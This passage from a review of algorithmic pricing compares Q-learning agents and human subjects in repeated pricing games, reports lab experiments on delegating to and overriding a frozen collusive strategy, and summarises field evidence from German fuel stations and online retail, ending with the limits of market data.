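| 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 59 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 14 (not significant) | 44 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 28 | −4 |

People cooperated more than Q-learners with standard exploration in all twelve combinations, and significantly more in eight. In the first row, where no equilibrium supports cooperation, people cooperated 8% of the time and the Q-learners never did. In the second row, where grim trigger sustains cooperation at any discount factor of 0.4 or more, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners less than 1%.

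People and Q-learners also used different strategies to cooperate. When the discount factor was at least 0.9 and the payoff from cooperation was at least 40, 83% to 95% of people played grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Q-learners often learned win-stay lose-shift, which people hardly ever use, or a rule that cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two players using that rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The rule is never a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting when the other cooperates.

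Part of this difference comes from the training. The Q-learners had the same partner throughout, while people in the laboratory changed partners after every game. When Kasberger and colleagues gave the Q-learners new partners from larger groups, the alternating rule disappeared and grim trigger became the most common way to cooperate, but the gap in cooperation remained. People also needed only a few games to learn, while the Q-learners trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds.

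Q-learners and people both often depart from equilibrium in this game, but in different ways. Q-learning is therefore a poor stand-in for people, and a good match between Q-learners and a rational benchmark does not show that managers would match it too.

### People against trained pricing strategies

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), people and Q-learners competed in the same market. Two or three firms sold identical products that cost nothing to make. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheapest firm if its price was at most 4, so 4 was the monopoly price. Werner used 1 as the competitive price. After each round, the game continued with 95% probability.

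Werner first trained Q-learners against each other, then picked a strategy that earned well, was hard to exploit and could recover from a price cut, and froze it for the experiment. The strategy charges 4 if, in the last round, every firm charged 4 or every firm charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. The table shows average market prices over three games.

| Who sets the prices | Two firms | Three firms |
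|---|---|---|
| Only people | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 | 2.48 (with one person) |
| Three algorithms | | 2.26 |

Two algorithms nearly reached the monopoly price, but one algorithm and one person charged no more than two people did. In markets with three firms, including one algorithm lowered the price. People also charged more with practice, and by their third game, groups of three charged 2.40, as much as three algorithms.

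The frozen strategy's rule for returning to a high price may explain the low price with one algorithm and two people. After any deviation, it returns to 4 only once all three firms have charged 1 in the same round, which two people may not think to do. An algorithm that copies its rivals has no such requirement. In an experiment by Normann and Sternberg (2022), one of three firms used a version of tit-for-tat, and prices were significantly higher than among three people. But the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals, so a rational firm might prefer to let a competitor install it.

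People may also need more time to collude than these experiments gave them. Werner's games lasted 11 to 25 rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018), 40 people chose quantities against an algorithm designed to reward cooperation. The median participant came close to the fully collusive quantity, but only after about 300 rounds.

### Would people delegate to the algorithm?

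Werner assigned the algorithm to firms. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let people decide for themselves whether to use the same frozen strategy in the same two-firm market. They assigned 300 participants to three versions of the experiment, with 100 in each:

- **Baseline:** people set all prices themselves.
- **Outsourcing:** before each game, a person could hand all pricing decisions to the algorithm until the game ended.
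- **Recommendation:** a person could ask for the algorithm's advice and override it in any round.

All participants practiced against the algorithm and then played five games. Those who could use it also saw how much firms had earned with and without it in Werner's experiment. Two firms that both use the algorithm's strategy are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 2/3. A firm that undercuts at a price of 3 earns 180 and then 30, while one that cooperates earns 120 in both rounds, so undercutting is less profitable at a discount factor of 0.95.

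Between 45% and 86% of people used the algorithm, depending on the version and the game. On average, 53% used it under outsourcing and 82% when they could override it. Both rates fell over time.

| Average market price | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Outsourcing | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommendation | 2.1 | 2.2 |

By the last game, people without the algorithm charged the highest prices. When people could outsource pricing to the algorithm, two firms that both did so always charged 4, but about half of the markets paired a firm that outsourced with a person who set their own prices. In 35% of these markets, the person undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round so that it would return to a high price, and then undercut it again.

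This cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round, 15 less than steady cooperation, while the delegator gets 15 instead of 120. Normann and colleagues conclude that these people wanted to beat their opponent and were willing to accept lower earnings to do it. The loss was small, which makes the explanation plausible, but some may not have compared the two averages.

The table gives the row player's average profit per round under outsourcing, which shows how this affected the choice between delegating and not delegating.

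| | Rival delegates | Rival sets own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 120 | 57 |
| Sets own prices | 95 | 50 |

Delegating was the better choice on average whatever the rival did, so people had no financial reason to stop. In the choice between Q-tables and DQN, by contrast, each firm gained by abandoning the algorithm that colludes. But earnings varied widely, and a delegator who met a repeated undercutter earned only about 21 a round. The comparison is also imperfect because people chose whether to delegate, and those who declined may have been more aggressive to begin with.

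People who could override the algorithm often did so at the wrong time. They followed its advice to charge 4 in only 50% to 79% of cases. When it recommended 1 as a punishment, 32% to 43% charged more. The algorithm keeps recommending 1 until both firms have charged it, so these well-meant higher prices prolonged the price war, in one market for up to 21 rounds.

### People who write their own pricing rules

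Many online sellers use software that follows fixed rules they set themselves, such as "match the cheapest rival". Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, asked people to build such rules on a dashboard. The rules of two participants then competed as firms for 50 rounds, and the pair repeated this five times. The firms took turns changing their prices within a range of 2 to 10, and the cheaper one made the sale.

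Cooperation need not unravel from the last round here, because participants choose their rules before play begins and the rules cannot refer to a particular round. Hillenbrand and colleagues checked all pairs of the 67,068 distinct strategies and found that every price from 2 to 10 can be a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection adds no further restriction, because the players commit in advance and make no later decisions.

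People charged more than the competitive price of 2 even without help. Prices rose when the dashboard warned against price wars, and they rose most when it also offered a button that set up tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10. Access to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. When Hillenbrand and colleagues let language models build the rules, reasoning models charged substantially more than people and often chose tit-for-tat. The dashboard's design can therefore help determine which of many equilibria firms reach, even without a learning algorithm.

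### German gas stations

The most detailed field evidence comes from Germany, where fuel stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013 and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in behavior, such as more price changes a day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

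Stations that expect higher margins may be more likely to buy the software. To separate cause from effect, the study used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, because a brand that supports the software makes adoption cheaper for each of its stations, whatever their local conditions. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarize the size of the effects in an article with the same title.

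| Stations | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters | About 15% higher |
| No competitor nearby | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher |

Better forecasts of demand or costs would probably help a station without competitors too, so the second row suggests that the software weakened competition. The last two rows resemble Werner's two-firm markets, where prices rose only if both firms used the algorithm.

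In an early draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents per liter and found that it began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, stations were more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices. Both findings are consistent with programs gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

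Learners like those of Calvano and colleagues would need more than a year of training if they started from scratch. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make 3,650 changes in a year, about one for each cell in a learner's Q-table. According to Clark and Ershov, commercial programs begin by training on past data.

### Other markets

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites two studies of online retail. A 2022 study by Leon Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. A 2023 study by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology. In Germany, by contrast, algorithmic pricing had no effect when only one of two gas stations adopted it.

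Faster software can raise prices without learned cooperation. If one firm's program always matches a cut within minutes, slower rivals gain almost nothing by cutting. MacKay calls this "algorithmic coercion". He told Gelman (2026), in *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more*, that prices could even exceed those of colluding firms, but that the research had not examined which companies do this.

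Algorithms may also lower prices. Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao studied nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon and found lower prices in categories where algorithms were common and shoppers considered few options, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*. One possible explanation is that sellers also compete for visibility, and their algorithms learned to spend less on it and passed on some of the savings.

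### What market data cannot show

None of these studies can show whether the firms use Q-learning. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about pricing technology is rarely available. In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) had to infer firms' pricing technology from job advertisements.

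Werner cites a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning, and a survey in which 27% of the pricing tools for online sellers were said to learn by themselves. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread, and Hillenbrand and colleagues describe fixed rules as far more common in online retail.

Market data also lack a rational benchmark. A gas station's Nash and monopoly prices depend on how many drivers would go elsewhere at each price, which researchers can only estimate. The German study therefore compares stations that use software with stations that don't. People in Werner's experiment already charged well above the competitive price, so an increase of almost 40% over markets run by people doesn't show how far prices are from the Nash price.

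Prices alone also cannot show whether the firms' strategies form an equilibrium, because records of actual prices mostly cover settled play. The records do include price cuts, but a station may cut its price because demand has fallen, and its rival may follow for the same reason.

The quick responses in Germany are compatible with grim trigger, which can be subgame-perfect, and with tit-for-tat, which usually is not. They could also come from a simple price-matching rule, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015.

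A regulator with access to the software could learn more. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. The regulator could also calculate the best-response gain, as researchers do with frozen Q-tables, but it would have to assume a demand formula and a discount factor.
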